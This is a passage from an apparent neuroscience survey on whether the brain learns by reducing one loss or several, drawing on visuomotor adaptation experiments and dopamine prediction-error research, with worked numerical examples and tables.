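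Another way is to infer the brain's reward function from behaviour or from signals in its reward system. Inferring rewards from behaviour, known as inverse reinforcement learning, has no unique answer. An animal that always chooses the burrow over the field may value it slightly more or a hundred times more. It may also value both equally and choose out of habit, since every choice is optimal if all rewards are equal. Researchers therefore have to assume how rational the animal is, and the standard methods work only in small, simplified environments. The survey suggests combining behaviour with recordings of reward prediction errors. If a signal equals the reward plus the new prediction minus the old one, a researcher who knew the signal and both predictions could calculate the reward. In practice, the signals differ from cell to cell and depend on the state of the body.

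Rewards are also more complicated than the drops of juice in a typical experiment. They arise inside the animal, have several components, weaken as needs are met and change over a lifetime. In birdsong, researchers can trace the source of the reward. A young songbird memorises its tutor's song, then practises. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when a note comes out better than expected and pause when it comes out worse. Because researchers know the bird is comparing its song with its tutor's, they can tell what the dopamine signal measures without inferring it from the bird's choices.

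The remaining way is to catalogue drives that evolved long ago and are shared by many species, such as hunger, thirst and parental care, and either build them into artificial agents or simulate animals that have them. The survey connects this with Byrnes's proposal to study the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he thinks innate drives originate. Studying the source of the drives is much less ambiguous than inferring them from behaviour, since a circuit that detects low blood sugar restricts what its output can mean. But the survey describes the tools for working out how genes build such circuits as limited, and the circuits behind social instincts are among the least understood.

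### Predictions that survive

A theory that the brain optimises one loss or many becomes testable when it is specific enough to be wrong. For ordinary gradient descent, stating the loss and the metric in advance is enough to predict the path and the end point. An experimenter could then disturb a few synapses and compare the recovery with the predicted path. Bredenberg and Savin add that the most useful predictions would refute a theory if they failed and count against many of its rivals if they held. A prediction that performance will improve fails the second requirement, since almost every theory predicts it.

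An experimenter could test for a single loss by altering the synapses of one area, measuring how learning in another changed, and then doing the reverse. Unequal effects would rule out a single loss under the ordinary Euclidean metric. A defender of the single loss could still appeal to a different metric, but would have to say which one. Repeated cycles would be stronger evidence against a single loss. If the synapses of two areas kept returning to the same states while the inputs and the animal's needs stayed constant, no fixed loss could be falling throughout. Learning that settles down is compatible with one loss or several, and so is a temporary rise in errors. Cycles would be difficult to find, because an animal's surroundings and needs are never quite constant and synapses also change at random.

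If two areas reduce conflicting losses, learning in one should sometimes raise the other's loss, and freezing plasticity in one should let the other improve. If both areas reduce a shared loss, freezing either should on average leave that loss higher than if both had kept learning. Testing this requires independent measures of both losses, so it would work best in tasks where the experimenter controls the errors directly.

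The clearest surviving predictions concern teaching signals. Theories differ in whether they require no feedback, one broadcast signal, or a separate signal for each neuron, and experimenters can block or imitate such signals. In mice, blocking receptors for acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, in the auditory cortex prevented learning from reward. Stimulating the cells that supply acetylcholine while a tone played lastingly improved animals' ability to tell that tone from others. If two kinds of learning use different signals, blocking one signal should stop one kind and spare the other. A theorist could still add the two goals into a single loss, but could not have predicted from the sum which kind of learning would survive.

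## Evidence from movement: two errors corrected at once

Reaching is one of the few kinds of behaviour in which an experimenter can control a person's errors directly. In a visuomotor rotation, for example, the person watches a cursor that follows their hand but moves at a fixed angle to the hand's true direction. People learn to compensate, and when the experimenter removes the rotation, they miss in the opposite direction for a while. This aftereffect shows that some of the learning was not deliberate, because a person can drop a deliberate correction at once.

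### A strategy that stops working

In *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006) put deliberate and automatic learning in conflict. Volunteers turned their wrists to move a cursor to one of eight targets, spaced 45° apart in a ring. The computer then rotated the cursor's path 45° anticlockwise. After two reaches that missed by about 45°, the experimenters explained the rotation to one group and told them to aim at the next target clockwise. This cancelled the rotation, so the cursor immediately went to the correct target.

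As the volunteers kept going, however, the cursor drifted clockwise, away from the correct target and towards the one they were aiming at. They all noticed they were getting worse, but none could say why. The experimenters then told them to aim at the correct target while the rotation was still on. They missed by 19° on average instead of 45°, so they had learned part of the rotation without intending to. When the same people aimed at the neighbouring target without the rotation, they could stop at once with no aftereffect, so the strategy alone did not cause one.

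Correcting one error can increase another. Measure angles clockwise from the correct target, and let s be the direction in which the person aims and x the extra turn that unconscious adaptation adds. The hand goes to s + x and the cursor to s + x − 45, which is also the target error, the gap between the cursor and the correct target. The prediction error, the gap between the cursor and the place where the person aimed, is x − 45. When the person first uses the strategy, s is 45 and x is 0, so the target error is zero but the prediction error is 45° in size. If x rises to 10, the prediction error shrinks to 35° and the target error grows to 10°.

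Mazzoni and Krakauer concluded that the motor system reduces the mismatch between predicted and seen movement even when this worsens performance on the task, while the conscious strategy serves to hit the target. A second group, which received no strategy, adapted at a similar rate over the first 24 reaches, though with only eighteen volunteers across both groups the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Later the groups diverged, and by the experimenters' measure the group without a strategy eventually learned 70.0 per cent of the rotation and the strategy group 42.3 per cent. Mazzoni and Krakauer suggested that the strategy group had become uneasy about their errors and were trying alternatives.

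### How the drift reverses

In *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, Taylor and Ivry (2011) repeated the experiment with 320 reaches, nearly four times as many. They divided thirty people into three groups, which differed in whether they could see circles marking where to aim.

| Circles | Largest drift | Error at end of training | Aftereffect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always visible | 14.8° | 0.3° | 19.2° |
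| Hidden once the hand moved | 10.0° | 5.9° | 10.4° |
| Never shown during the rotation | 3.2° | 1.0° | 6.8° |

Visible circles led to the most drift, probably because they gave the brain a precise place to compare with the cursor. In the group that could always see them, the drift peaked after about 64 reaches and had vanished by the end of training. The aftereffect was 19.2°, so the unconscious adaptation was still there and they must have changed their aim. If adaptation turned the hand by 19° and the cursor was on target, the aim had moved from 45° to about 26°. Taylor and Ivry did not measure aim directly, but a few participants reported aiming somewhere between the two circles.

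In Taylor and Ivry's model, unconscious adaptation reduces the prediction error and the strategy reduces the target error. In a simplified version, each reach corrects x by 1/64 of the prediction error and s by 1/64 of the target error. The drift reaches nearly 17° after 64 reaches and falls to 1.5° after 320, much as it did in the experiment, but x ends close to 45°, far above the measured aftereffect. The full model fits better because its adaptation fades slightly from one reach to the next and so levels off sooner. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, Wilterson and Taylor (2021) found that unconscious adaptation still reached a plateau after five days of training.

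The changes in this model are not the ordinary gradient of any loss, because x and s don't affect each other equally. Raising x changes how fast the strategy moves, but raising s has no effect on how x moves, because the aim cancels out of the prediction error. Temporal-difference learning has the same one-way influence between its predictions for the tone and the light. The two errors conflict only while the person keeps aiming away from the target. Both are zero when s is 0 and x is 45, which means that the person aims straight at the target and adaptation makes the whole correction.

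It is less clear that the strategy results from loss reduction. Two of the ten people who could always see the circles changed their reaches abruptly, as someone might after having an idea, and the other eight changed theirs gradually. Conscious reasoning about where to aim could produce either pattern without gradual synaptic changes like those the model describes for adaptation.

### An error that people know they cannot control

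Morehead, Taylor and colleagues (2017), in *Characteristics of Implicit Sensorimotor Adaptation Revealed by Task-irrelevant Clamped Feedback*, removed the target error from the task. They clamped the cursor so that it always moved at the same angle from the target, whichever way the hand went. They told participants this and asked them to ignore the cursor and reach straight for the target. With the cursor clamped at 45°, participants' hands still drifted about 15.5° in the opposite direction. All of them were surprised to learn later that they had not been reaching straight.

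Two other groups saw an ordinary 45° rotation. The group that tried to compensate for it turned their hands by 42.3°, and the group that tried to ignore it drifted by 14.1°. The experimenters then hid the cursor and asked everyone to reach straight for the target. The aftereffects were 14.6° for the clamp group, 12.3° for the group that had compensated and 14.1° for the group that had ignored the rotation, with no reliable difference. Intentions had little effect on the unconscious part of the learning. In a separate experiment, patients with degeneration of the cerebellum drifted by about 5°, compared with about 12° for healthy people of the same age, which fits the older proposal that the cerebellum learns from detailed errors.

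The clamp also stops a learning rule from reducing its usual loss. The cursor stays 45° off target whatever the hand does, so the gradient of its error with respect to every synapse is zero, and exact gradient descent would change nothing. The brain still changes its commands, using a rule that normally works because turning the hand changes what the person sees.

The size of the correction suggests the shape of the loss. Morehead and colleagues found that clamps of between 7.5° and 95° produced about the same rate of learning and similar aftereffects, while clamps of 135° and 175° produced no adaptation. If the loss were the squared error, a 95° error would require a correction almost 13 times as large as a 7.5° error would. Corrections of a constant size fit a loss that rises linearly, like the absolute error. In *Invariant errors reveal limitations in motor correction*, Kim, Morehead and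 colleagues (2018) found that corrections do grow with the error below 6°, so the loss would be curved near zero and straight further out.

The plateau is harder to explain, since the visible error never shrinks. Forgetting could balance learning: if each reach adds 0.4° of adaptation and the person loses 2 per cent of the total between reaches, adaptation stops at 20°, where the loss is also 0.4°. Alternatively, the relevant error may be one that does shrink. According to *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment*, the sight of the cursor changes where people feel their hand is, and the hand turns the other way until it feels on target. The loss is then the gap between the felt hand and the target, which can reach zero while the cursor is still 45° away. *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation*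 tested a different source of error by having people aim the cursor by pushing on a fixed handle, without moving the hand, and concludes that predictions based on the outgoing motor command also contribute to adaptation.

### Hitting the target still matters

Kim, Parvin and Ivry (2019), in *The influence of task outcome on implicit motor learning*, found that the automatic process in the clamp experiments responds to success, although those experiments seem to show that it does not. They clamped the cursor 3.5° from the centre of the target and gave three groups of sixteen people targets of different sizes. The cursor landed wholly inside the largest target, half inside the middle one and outside the smallest. Everyone knew that they did not control the cursor, but late in training the group whose cursor landed wholly inside the target had adapted about 35 per cent less than the others.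 The group whose cursor landed half inside adapted about as much as the group whose cursor landed outside.

The reduction was again about 35 per cent in a second experiment, which used a 1.75° clamp and nearly three times as many reaches to each target. Kim and colleagues also checked whether people aimed less precisely at a large target, which would blur their predictions and weaken the error. They found no sign of this in how much the reaches varied before the clamp.

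Their modelling was evidence against the idea that a hit acts as a reward that strengthens whichever movement came before it. Two explanations remained. Hitting the target may weaken learning from prediction errors, in which case there is one loss, with a learning rate that depends on the outcome. Or missing the target may be an error in its own right, with its own unconscious learning process, in which case there are two losses.

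### One error for two learners

In *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* (2022), Albert, Jang and colleagues, including Krakauer, argued that unconscious learning often follows the same target error as the strategy, so that each leaves less error for the other to learn from. Let r be the size of the rotation, s the size of the strategic correction, and p the share of its error that unconscious learning eventually corrects. Unconscious adaptation ends at p × r, whatever the strategy, if that error is the prediction error, and at p × (r − s) if it is the target error.

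They tested this with a 30° rotation. They estimated p at 0.86 from people who had too little time before each reach to work out a strategy. Someone with more time who aims 5° to one side to counter the rotation leaves 25° uncorrected, so they should adapt by 0.86 × 25 = 21.5°. Someone who aims 15° to one side should adapt by 12.9°. Among people with unlimited time, each extra degree of strategic aiming went with 0.90° less adaptation, close to the predicted 0.86°.

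Part of this match comes from the method. The experimenters calculated each person's strategy by subtracting unconscious adaptation from the total correction, so overestimating one meant underestimating the other. When they measured the two at different times in a second experiment, the relationship remained strong. People who adapted more also tended to correct less of the rotation overall. This is evidence against another explanation, that people adapted to prediction errors and chose a strategy to make up whatever was missing, because in that case those who adapted more would have corrected more overall.

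Comparisons between groups are more convincing because the experimenters changed people's strategies. In an earlier study that Albert and colleagues reanalysed, coaching people about the rotation increased their strategies by about 10° and reduced unconscious adaptation by about 32 per cent. In the team's own experiment, introducing a 60° rotation in four steps instead of all at once reduced strategies by 10° and increased unconscious adaptation by about 80 per cent.

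A shared target error can't explain the original drift, because the strategy cut that error to zero before the drift began. Albert and colleagues proposed that when people can see both the correct target and an aiming point, unconscious learning follows the cursor's distance from each. While the aim stays at 45°, the error from the aiming point pulls x towards 45 and the error from the target pulls it towards 0, so without forgetting x would settle at 22.5. With forgetting, the equations imply that a learner who corrects 70 per cent of the rotation without a strategy should correct 0.7/1.7, or about 41 per cent, with one. Mazzoni and Krakauer's figures were 70.0 and 42.3 per cent. The agreement is only rough, because the two groups' first aftereffects, 25.4° and 18.5°, were closer together than those percentages.

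Albert and colleagues describe two learning modules, one for each error. Because the modules' outputs add and they learn at the same rate, they are equivalent to a single learner that reduces the sum of the two squared errors, just as the two losses on one weight earlier combined into one loss with a target in between. Neither the two-module version nor the single-learner version explains why people without circles still had a 6.8° aftereffect. Albert and colleagues accept that a true prediction error probably drives some learning when there is no second target.

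### Measuring the penalty

Researchers have also tried to infer the loss behind movement from where people aim. In 2004 Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert had people aim a virtual pea-shooter whose shots scattered unevenly, with a longer tail on one side. The best place to aim depends on how the penalty grows with the error. For the earlier target that was usually at 0 but sometimes at 10, the best aim is 0 if the penalty is the absolute error, about 0.6 if it is the error raised to the power 1.5, and 2 if it is the squared error. People aimed as if the penalty grew roughly with the square of small errors but more slowly for large ones. This resembles the curve the clamp experiments suggest, although choosing an aim and adapting unconsciously need not involve the same loss.

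*Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* used a similar method to separate two penalties. The computer shifted the cursor sideways by random amounts, and the average shift differed from the most common one. People who saw how far they had missed compensated for the average shift, which minimises the squared error. People who found out only whether they had hit the target compensated for the most common shift, which produces more hits. People who received both kinds of feedback still compensated for the average shift and kept missing, although hits earned them money.

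Given the same scatter of shifts, people therefore reached different optima depending on the feedback they received, and when the optima conflicted, the visible error dominated. *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation* also reports that people rely more on reward when they see the cursor less clearly, and that learning from reward does not change where they expect their hand to go.

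Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, looked for losses in the shape of movements instead. Twenty people closed their eyes and quickly touched a tall vertical bar from five starting arm positions. They could touch it at any height, which left the choice of path largely to them. Many proposed costs predict almost the same path to a single point but quite different paths to a bar. Berret and colleagues then used inverse optimal control, which searches for the cost that would make the recorded movements optimal. The best match to the average movements combined mechanical work at the joints with a penalty for rapid joint acceleration, and it fitted better than any single cost they tried.

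A fitted mixture doesn't prove that the brain has separate losses. Researchers using this method assume that the movements are optimal and search only among the costs they have listed. A mixture also can't fit worse than either of its costs alone, because it includes each as a special case. Two listed costs can also approximate one that is missing from the list. For example, the average of e and e² stays within about 0.03 of e to the power 1.5 when e is between 0 and 1, so a researcher who listed only e and e² could find a mixture where there was a single cost. Even if both costs are real, the brain could represent only their sum, or use neither and repeat habits that happen to be efficient, as in the wrist experiments.

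Experiments that change one factor at a time would give better evidence. Berret and colleagues cite experiments in which tiring the muscles shifted the balance between accuracy and saving energy. One fixed loss can't easily explain that shift, although a single loss that depends on the state of the body could. *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction* found that people correcting a disturbed movement behaved as if their loss penalised the correction as well as the remaining error, although they had been asked only to reduce the error.

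### What neural recordings add

When monkeys move a cursor through a brain–computer interface, the experimenter knows exactly how each neuron's activity affects the cursor, and so can work out which changes in activity help. Hennig and colleagues reviewed these experiments and identified three features of learning that optimising a single objective does not readily explain.

The recorded neurons outnumber the directions in which the cursor can move, so many patterns of activity produce the same movement. An optimiser could change how the neurons vary together to suit a new mapping, but this variability stayed much the same as the monkeys learned. Even this simple task seemed to involve several learning processes, including the fast reduction of direction errors and the slower rise in reward described earlier. Some large changes in activity had little to do with the task. Activity sometimes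 shifted abruptly across the whole population, in a way that suggested a change in arousal, and it did so whether the shift moved the cursor towards the target or away from it.

A theorist can treat the fixed variability as a constraint on what the circuit can do, and can give each of the several processes its own objective. The abrupt shifts are harder to account for, because some of them made performance worse. They were also regular enough that researchers could use them to predict which targets a monkey would learn quickly. An account based only on the task's loss would leave out this source of differences in learning speed.

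## Evidence from dopamine: one reward signal or several

The movement experiments mostly infer teaching signals from behaviour, but in learning from reward, researchers can record a likely teaching signal, dopamine, as it happens. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that a small population of midbrain neurons releases across much of the brain, above all in the striatum, part of the basal ganglia. On the classical account, all of these neurons broadcast the same number, the reward prediction error, which is the reward received or newly expected minus the reward expected before. Food, water and safety would then have to share a single teaching signal.

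### The classical signal

The usual formula comes from temporal-difference learning:

δ = r + γV(now) − V(before)

Here δ is the error, r is the reward just received, and the two V terms are the current and previous predictions of future reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a tone precedes a drop of juice worth 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each error changes the earlier prediction by half the error. The tone comes at unpredictable times, so the prediction just before it stays close to zero. On the first trial the tone predicts nothing and causes no error. The juice causes an error of 1, which raises the tone's prediction to 0.5. On the second trial the tone causes an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the juice an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the tone's prediction rises to 0.75. After many trials the tone causes an error of 0.9 and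 the juice none. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues noticed that monkeys' dopamine neurons behaved like this formula. The neurons fired at a cue that predicted reward and responded less to an expected reward, and their firing fell below its resting rate when an expected reward did not come. In *Multiple Dopamine Systems*, Watabe-Uchida and Uchida (2019) describe their laboratory's recordings of mouse dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, one of the midbrain regions that contain such neurons. The neurons were so alike that each one's response to reward was a scaled copy of the others'.

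Work on the circuit also supports the formula. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that stimulating one class of neurons in the ventral striatum made dopamine neurons respond to changes in the stimulation, much as the formula responds to changes in V. During long, steady stimulation, the dopamine neurons' activity settled below its resting level, and lower still when the stimulation was stronger. The formula gives the same result, since with γ at 0.9 and no reward, a constant V of 1 gives an error of −0.1 and a constant V of 2 gives −0.2.

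Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, nevertheless call the original account "probably too simple". Dopamine neurons differ from one another more than that account allows. They might carry different parts of one error about one reward, reflect different predictions about the same reward, or signal errors about something other than reward. Only the last would mean that the brain uses dopamine to learn to pursue or predict separate things.

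### Varied responses in one task

Engelhard, Finkelstein and colleagues (2019), in *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons*, imaged 303 dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of 20 mice. The mice moved along a virtual corridor where towers appeared briefly on the left and right, and earned a drop of water if they turned at the end towards the side with more towers. They chose correctly about 78 per cent of the time. Of the 303 neurons, 284 responded to at least one of six variables.

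| Variable | Neurons that responded, out of 303 |
|---|---|
| Reward at the end of the trial | 232 (77%) |
| Speed, acceleration or angle of view | 137 (45%) |
| Whether the previous trial was rewarded | 95 (31%) |
| Position in the corridor | 91 (30%) |
| Towers | 77 (25%) |
| Whether the mouse was about to choose correctly | 69 (23%) |

The neurons fell into five clusters, each most responsive to a different variable while the mouse was in the corridor, and neurons in the same cluster tended to lie near one another. Every cluster also contained neurons that responded to the water. A model based on the six variables accounted for only about 26 per cent of the variation in activity. Adding the activity of other simultaneously recorded neurons raised this to 51 per cent, so the neurons also shared fluctuations that had no obvious connection with the task.

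### One reward read through many features

The best reply to these findings keeps the single reward and changes how the brain describes the situation. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* calls it the feature-specific model. It supposes that the brain represents the current situation as a list of features f₁, f₂ and so on, and predicts reward by adding them up, each with its own weight w. Each dopamine neuron receives only part of this sum. With N neurons, neuron i signals

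δᵢ = r/N + γwᵢfᵢ(now) − wᵢfᵢ(before)

The neurons' errors add up to the classical error, but each neuron alone looks specialised. Suppose there are only two neurons and γ is 1. The first neuron's feature is how far the mouse has come along the corridor, from 0 to 1, with a weight of 0.4. The second neuron's feature switches from 0 to 1 when one side has clearly more towers than the other, and its weight is 0.3. When the mouse covers a quarter of the corridor, only the first neuron responds, with a signal of 0.1. When one side takes a clear lead, only the second responds, with a signal of 0.3. At the end, the mouse gets water, a reward of 1 that is split equally between the neurons, so they signal 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Both respond to the reward, as most of the real neurons did, and their total of 0.3 is the classical error for a reward of 1 when the mouse had predicted 0.7.

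The model predicts that neurons that respond to towers should respond more to a tower on the side that is already ahead, which makes a correct choice more likely, than to one on the other side, which makes the decision harder. A purely sensory response would not show this difference. Some of the researchers who made the original recordings reanalysed them and found it. They also trained an artificial network with a single reward on the same maze. Its errors partly reflected the pattern on the corridor walls, which repeated every 43 centimetres and had nothing to do with reward. Even a dopamine response to something irrelevant to reward is therefore weak evidence for a second objective.

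Anatomy gives the model some support. Dopamine neurons that send their axons to the dorsomedial striatum respond to visual features, and that part of the striatum receives input directly from visual cortex. The dopamine neurons could get their visual signals from the superior colliculus instead, in which case the model would explain less.

Whether the feature-specific model has one loss depends on how thoroughly dopamine mixes in the striatum. If every synapse receives the sum of the neurons' signals, the learner is the same as the classical one. If the signals stay separate, each feature has to predict its own share of the reward independently. In the earlier example of the person who flinches at a spider in the kitchen, a shared error drove the weight for "spider" to 1 and the weight for "kitchen" to 0. If each input instead tries to predict half of the flinch, and half of the visits to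 the kitchen involve a spider, the weights settle at 0.5 and 0.25. The person then predicts 0.75 when a spider is present and 0.25 when the kitchen is empty. Separate channels would therefore have separate losses and predict the flinch less accurately, even though there is still only one outcome to predict.

Dopamine axons branch so widely that some mixing of their signals seems certain. *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* used a simulation to show that this broad projection could still give different striatal neurons usefully different errors. Those errors came from one task, however, so a dopamine signal with many values is compatible with a single objective. Backpropagation likewise derived two teaching signals from one loss in the network with two weights.

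### Several predictions about one reward

Neurons can also differ because they predict the same reward in different ways, some perhaps optimistically and others pessimistically. Suppose a cue leads to 10 drops of water or none, with equal chances. A learner that corrects upward and downward errors at the same rate settles on a prediction of 5. If it corrects upward errors three times as fast, it settles at 7.5, where upward corrections (3 × 2.5) balance downward ones (1 × 7.5). A learner with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. Together, the three predictions describe the range of outcomes as well as the average, which theorists call distributional coding. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that this coding differs between neurons that project to different parts of the striatum.

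Dopamine neurons can also differ in how heavily they discount future rewards. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats, dopamine signals are slowest in the ventral striatum, faster in the dorsomedial striatum and fastest in the dorsolateral striatum. Along the same gradient, the signals average past rewards over shorter periods and discount future ones more steeply. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals between presumed dopamine neurons and presumed striatal projection neurons in behaving monkeys* describes one dopamine neuron, deep in the midbrain, whose responses fitted a discount factor of 0.66, and another, nearer the surface, that fitted 0.00. With a factor of 0.66, a reward two steps away is worth 0.66², or about 0.44, of an immediate one. With a factor of 0.00, only the immediate reward counts.

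Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built an agent out of many small learners, each with its own discount factor, and found that the whole agent discounted the future differently from any of its parts. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent averages the learners' predictions, a reward t steps away is worth 1/(1 + t) of an immediate one. Offered one drop now or two drops three steps later, the agent takes the single drop, because the two later drops are worth only half an immediate drop. If both options move ten steps further away, they are worth 1/11 (about 0.09) and 2/14 (about 0.14), so the agent prefers the two drops. An agent with one discount factor never reverses its preference, because the extra ten steps reduce the value of both options by the same proportion.

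Several discount factors count as several losses in the sense that each learner has its own target and error, but they matter much less for the number of goals because the learners all predict the same reward. If each learner has its own synapses, none of them interferes with another. A conflict arises only if different regions act on their own predictions. Given a choice between one drop now and three drops two steps later, a region with the monkey neuron's factor of 0.66 would value the later option at 1.31 drops and favour waiting, while a region with a factor of 0 would favour the immediate drop. Dopamine recordings don't show whether the brain averages the predictions or lets the regions compete. Silencing one region at a time and measuring whether the animal becomes more or less patient would be more informative.

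### A separate teacher for threats

The strongest evidence that some dopamine neurons signal something other than reward comes from the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. Menegas and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, compared this region with the ventral striatum in mice. In the ventral striatum, the activity of dopamine axons rose with the amount of water and fell after an air puff, a bitter taste or a missing reward. In the tail, water had little effect, but the axons responded strongly to air puffs and loud sounds, and more strongly the more intense the stimulus. The axons also responded to unfamiliar stimuli, but not to a bitter taste or a missing reward.

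The experimenters then stimulated the axons with light when mice chose one of two sides. Stimulation in the ventral striatum drew the mice towards that side, and stimulation in the tail drove them away from it. According to Watabe-Uchida and Uchida, killing the neurons that supply the tail stopped mice from avoiding a side where they received air puffs, but the mice still learned to avoid a side with a bitter taste or less water. Siciliano, Mills and Tye (2018), in *Double threat in striatal dopamine signaling*, speculate that the tail responds to events that might mean imminent bodily harm. A sudden rush of air could be a predator, whereas a bitter drink is only a reason to choose differently.

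The feature-specific model has trouble explaining dopamine in the tail of the striatum. All of the model's neurons share the same reward, so a bad outcome should lower the activity of nearly all of them, and extra dopamine should make an animal more likely to repeat what it did. But in the tail, a bad outcome raises dopamine, and the animal learns to stay away. Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2024) reported in a conference abstract that the dopamine neurons that project there signal a prediction error for unpleasant events while animals learn to fear a cue, and that this learning depends on them.

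Vamplew and colleagues' argument for storing the values of food and water separately also applies to danger. If an unfamiliar place has water worth 1 and a danger worth −1, a single error combining the two would be zero, and the animal would learn nothing about either.

In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025) created a conflict between threat and reward without causing pain. Thirsty mice left a shelter to fetch water at the far end of a 90-centimetre box. In some sessions, a moving object called a "monster" stood near the water and charged back and forth with a loud noise whenever a mouse crossed an invisible line. On the first day the mice fled, and after a few trials many turned back before reaching the line. Over the following days they gradually learned to get the water anyway.

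In 19 mice, dopamine in the tail rose when the monster charged, and mice with larger responses avoided the monster more often (correlation 0.69). The team then killed the neurons that supply the tail in six mice. These mice collected water normally when there was no monster, and when it was present they collected more than the six control mice did. They still ran back to the shelter quickly, so they had evidently noticed the monster. Conversely, a drug that raises dopamine in the tail made mice avoid a small monster that untreated mice mostly ignored.

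The mice without these neurons were bolder from their first meeting with the monster, before they could have learned anything about it. Dopamine in the tail therefore influences current behaviour as well as future behaviour, so this experiment is less clear evidence for a teaching signal than the air-puff results. But when the team stimulated dopamine axons in the tail while mice saw and heard something new, striatal neurons kept responses that would otherwise have weakened by the next day, which looks like learning.

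More recent work finds a less clear division between reward and threat. *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum supports global and local evaluation in reward-threat conflict*, a 2026 preprint, used a similar monster task and found that killing the dopamine neurons that supply the ventral striatum impaired avoidance, much as killing those that supply the tail did. Ventral dopamine followed the mouse's speed towards its current goal, water or shelter. Dopamine in the tail followed how near the monster was and how the mouse was facing it. The ventral signal seems to represent safety and water as the same kind of value, while the tail adds a separate estimate of immediate danger. Dopamine's response to threat can also affect learning about reward. In *Competing valence-related roles of dopamine in the tail of the striatum*, mice learned that a smell predicted either an air puff or water.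 Dopamine in the tail responded less to the air puff as the mice got used to it, and when experimenters prevented this decline, they were worse at learning about the water.

### Errors about actions and neutral cues

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) studied the same region and came to a different conclusion. They rewarded mice for going to a port on one side after mostly low tones and to a port on the other side after mostly high ones. Killing the dopamine neurons that supply the tail in nine mice slowed their learning and lowered the best score they reached, compared with five controls. Yet dopamine in the tail hardly responded to the reward and did not respond to the sounds at all. It rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain.

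Greenstreet and colleagues propose that the signal is an action prediction error, the difference between the action the mouse takes and how strongly it predicted that action. Reward isn't part of the calculation. Suppose a mouse hears high tones, its habit system gives a probability of 0.5 to going left, and each error changes the prediction by a fifth of the error's size. If the mouse goes left, the error is 0.5 and the prediction rises to 0.6. The next time it does so, the error is 0.4.

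The recordings fit this account. The movement signal shrank as the mice learned the task, and it was smaller when a mouse had just made the same choice after the same sound. When the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger signal. The signal did not change when rewards were larger or smaller than expected, or when the value of the action changed. This is hard to explain with the feature-specific model, which its supporters have extended to movement responses, because in that model a feature's effect on a dopamine neuron depends on how well it predicts reward. Stimulating dopamine in the tail as mice made a choice also made them more likely to repeat that choice after similar sounds, but the same stimulation at the time of the outcome had no effect.

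The action prediction error is a loss that doesn't depend on reward, but adding it can help a brain gain more reward, so it hardly amounts to a separate goal. Greenstreet and colleagues simulated a learner that had only action prediction errors, and it never learned the task because it reinforced its existing choices, which were random. A learner with only reward prediction errors did learn the task, and one with both learned faster. Reward prediction errors train the correct choice, and action prediction errors then store it as a habit. In the mice, shutting down neurons in the tail of the striatum began to impair choices consistently only once the mice were getting more than 65 per cent right, when there was a habit to store.

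The stimulation results conflict. Menegas and colleagues found that mice avoided stimulation of the tail of the striatum, whereas Greenstreet and colleagues found no sign that mice disliked it, even at higher power than was needed to affect learning. They did see responses to threats in the same region of the same mice. They suggest that two genetically different types of dopamine neuron supply the tail, one signalling threats and the other movements. Timing may matter too, since the stimulation that mice avoided came with the outcome, while the stimulation that led them to repeat a choice came with the choice. Stimulating each type of neuron separately, at each moment, in the same mice could test both ideas.

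Dopamine also seems to signal errors in predicting events that have no value. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in two parts of the striatum of rats during sensory preconditioning, in which an animal first learns that one neutral cue is followed by another, and only later that the second cue leads to reward. Dopamine release in both regions tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues as well as errors in predicting reward. A pure reward prediction error should be zero when no reward is involved. A defender of the classical account could say that animals find novelty rewarding, as theorists have already proposed to explain why new stimuli excite dopamine neurons. But if every surprise counts as a reward, the term "reward" can no longer be used to distinguish one objective from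 another.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Two changes to an experiment in which mice learn that a tone predicts water would help to tell the three explanations apart. In the first, the experimenter uses each mouse's choices to find an amount of food it values as much as the water, then plays the tone together with a new light and delivers the food instead. If water and food are each worth 1, a learner with one value has an error of 1 − 1 = 0, so it should learn nothing about the light. A learner that keeps separate values has an error of −1 for water and +1 for food, so it learns that the light predicts food. The second change is to lengthen the delay before the reward and compare how quickly the response to the tone falls in different brain regions.

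| Explanation | Water replaced by equally valued food | Longer delay before the reward |
|---|---|---|
| One reward read through many features | Errors sum to zero; little learning about the light | Response to the tone falls at the same rate everywhere |
| Several predictions about one reward | No error; little learning about the light | Response falls faster in some regions than others |
| Separate quantities | Opposite errors for food and water; the mouse learns that the light predicts food | No particular pattern |

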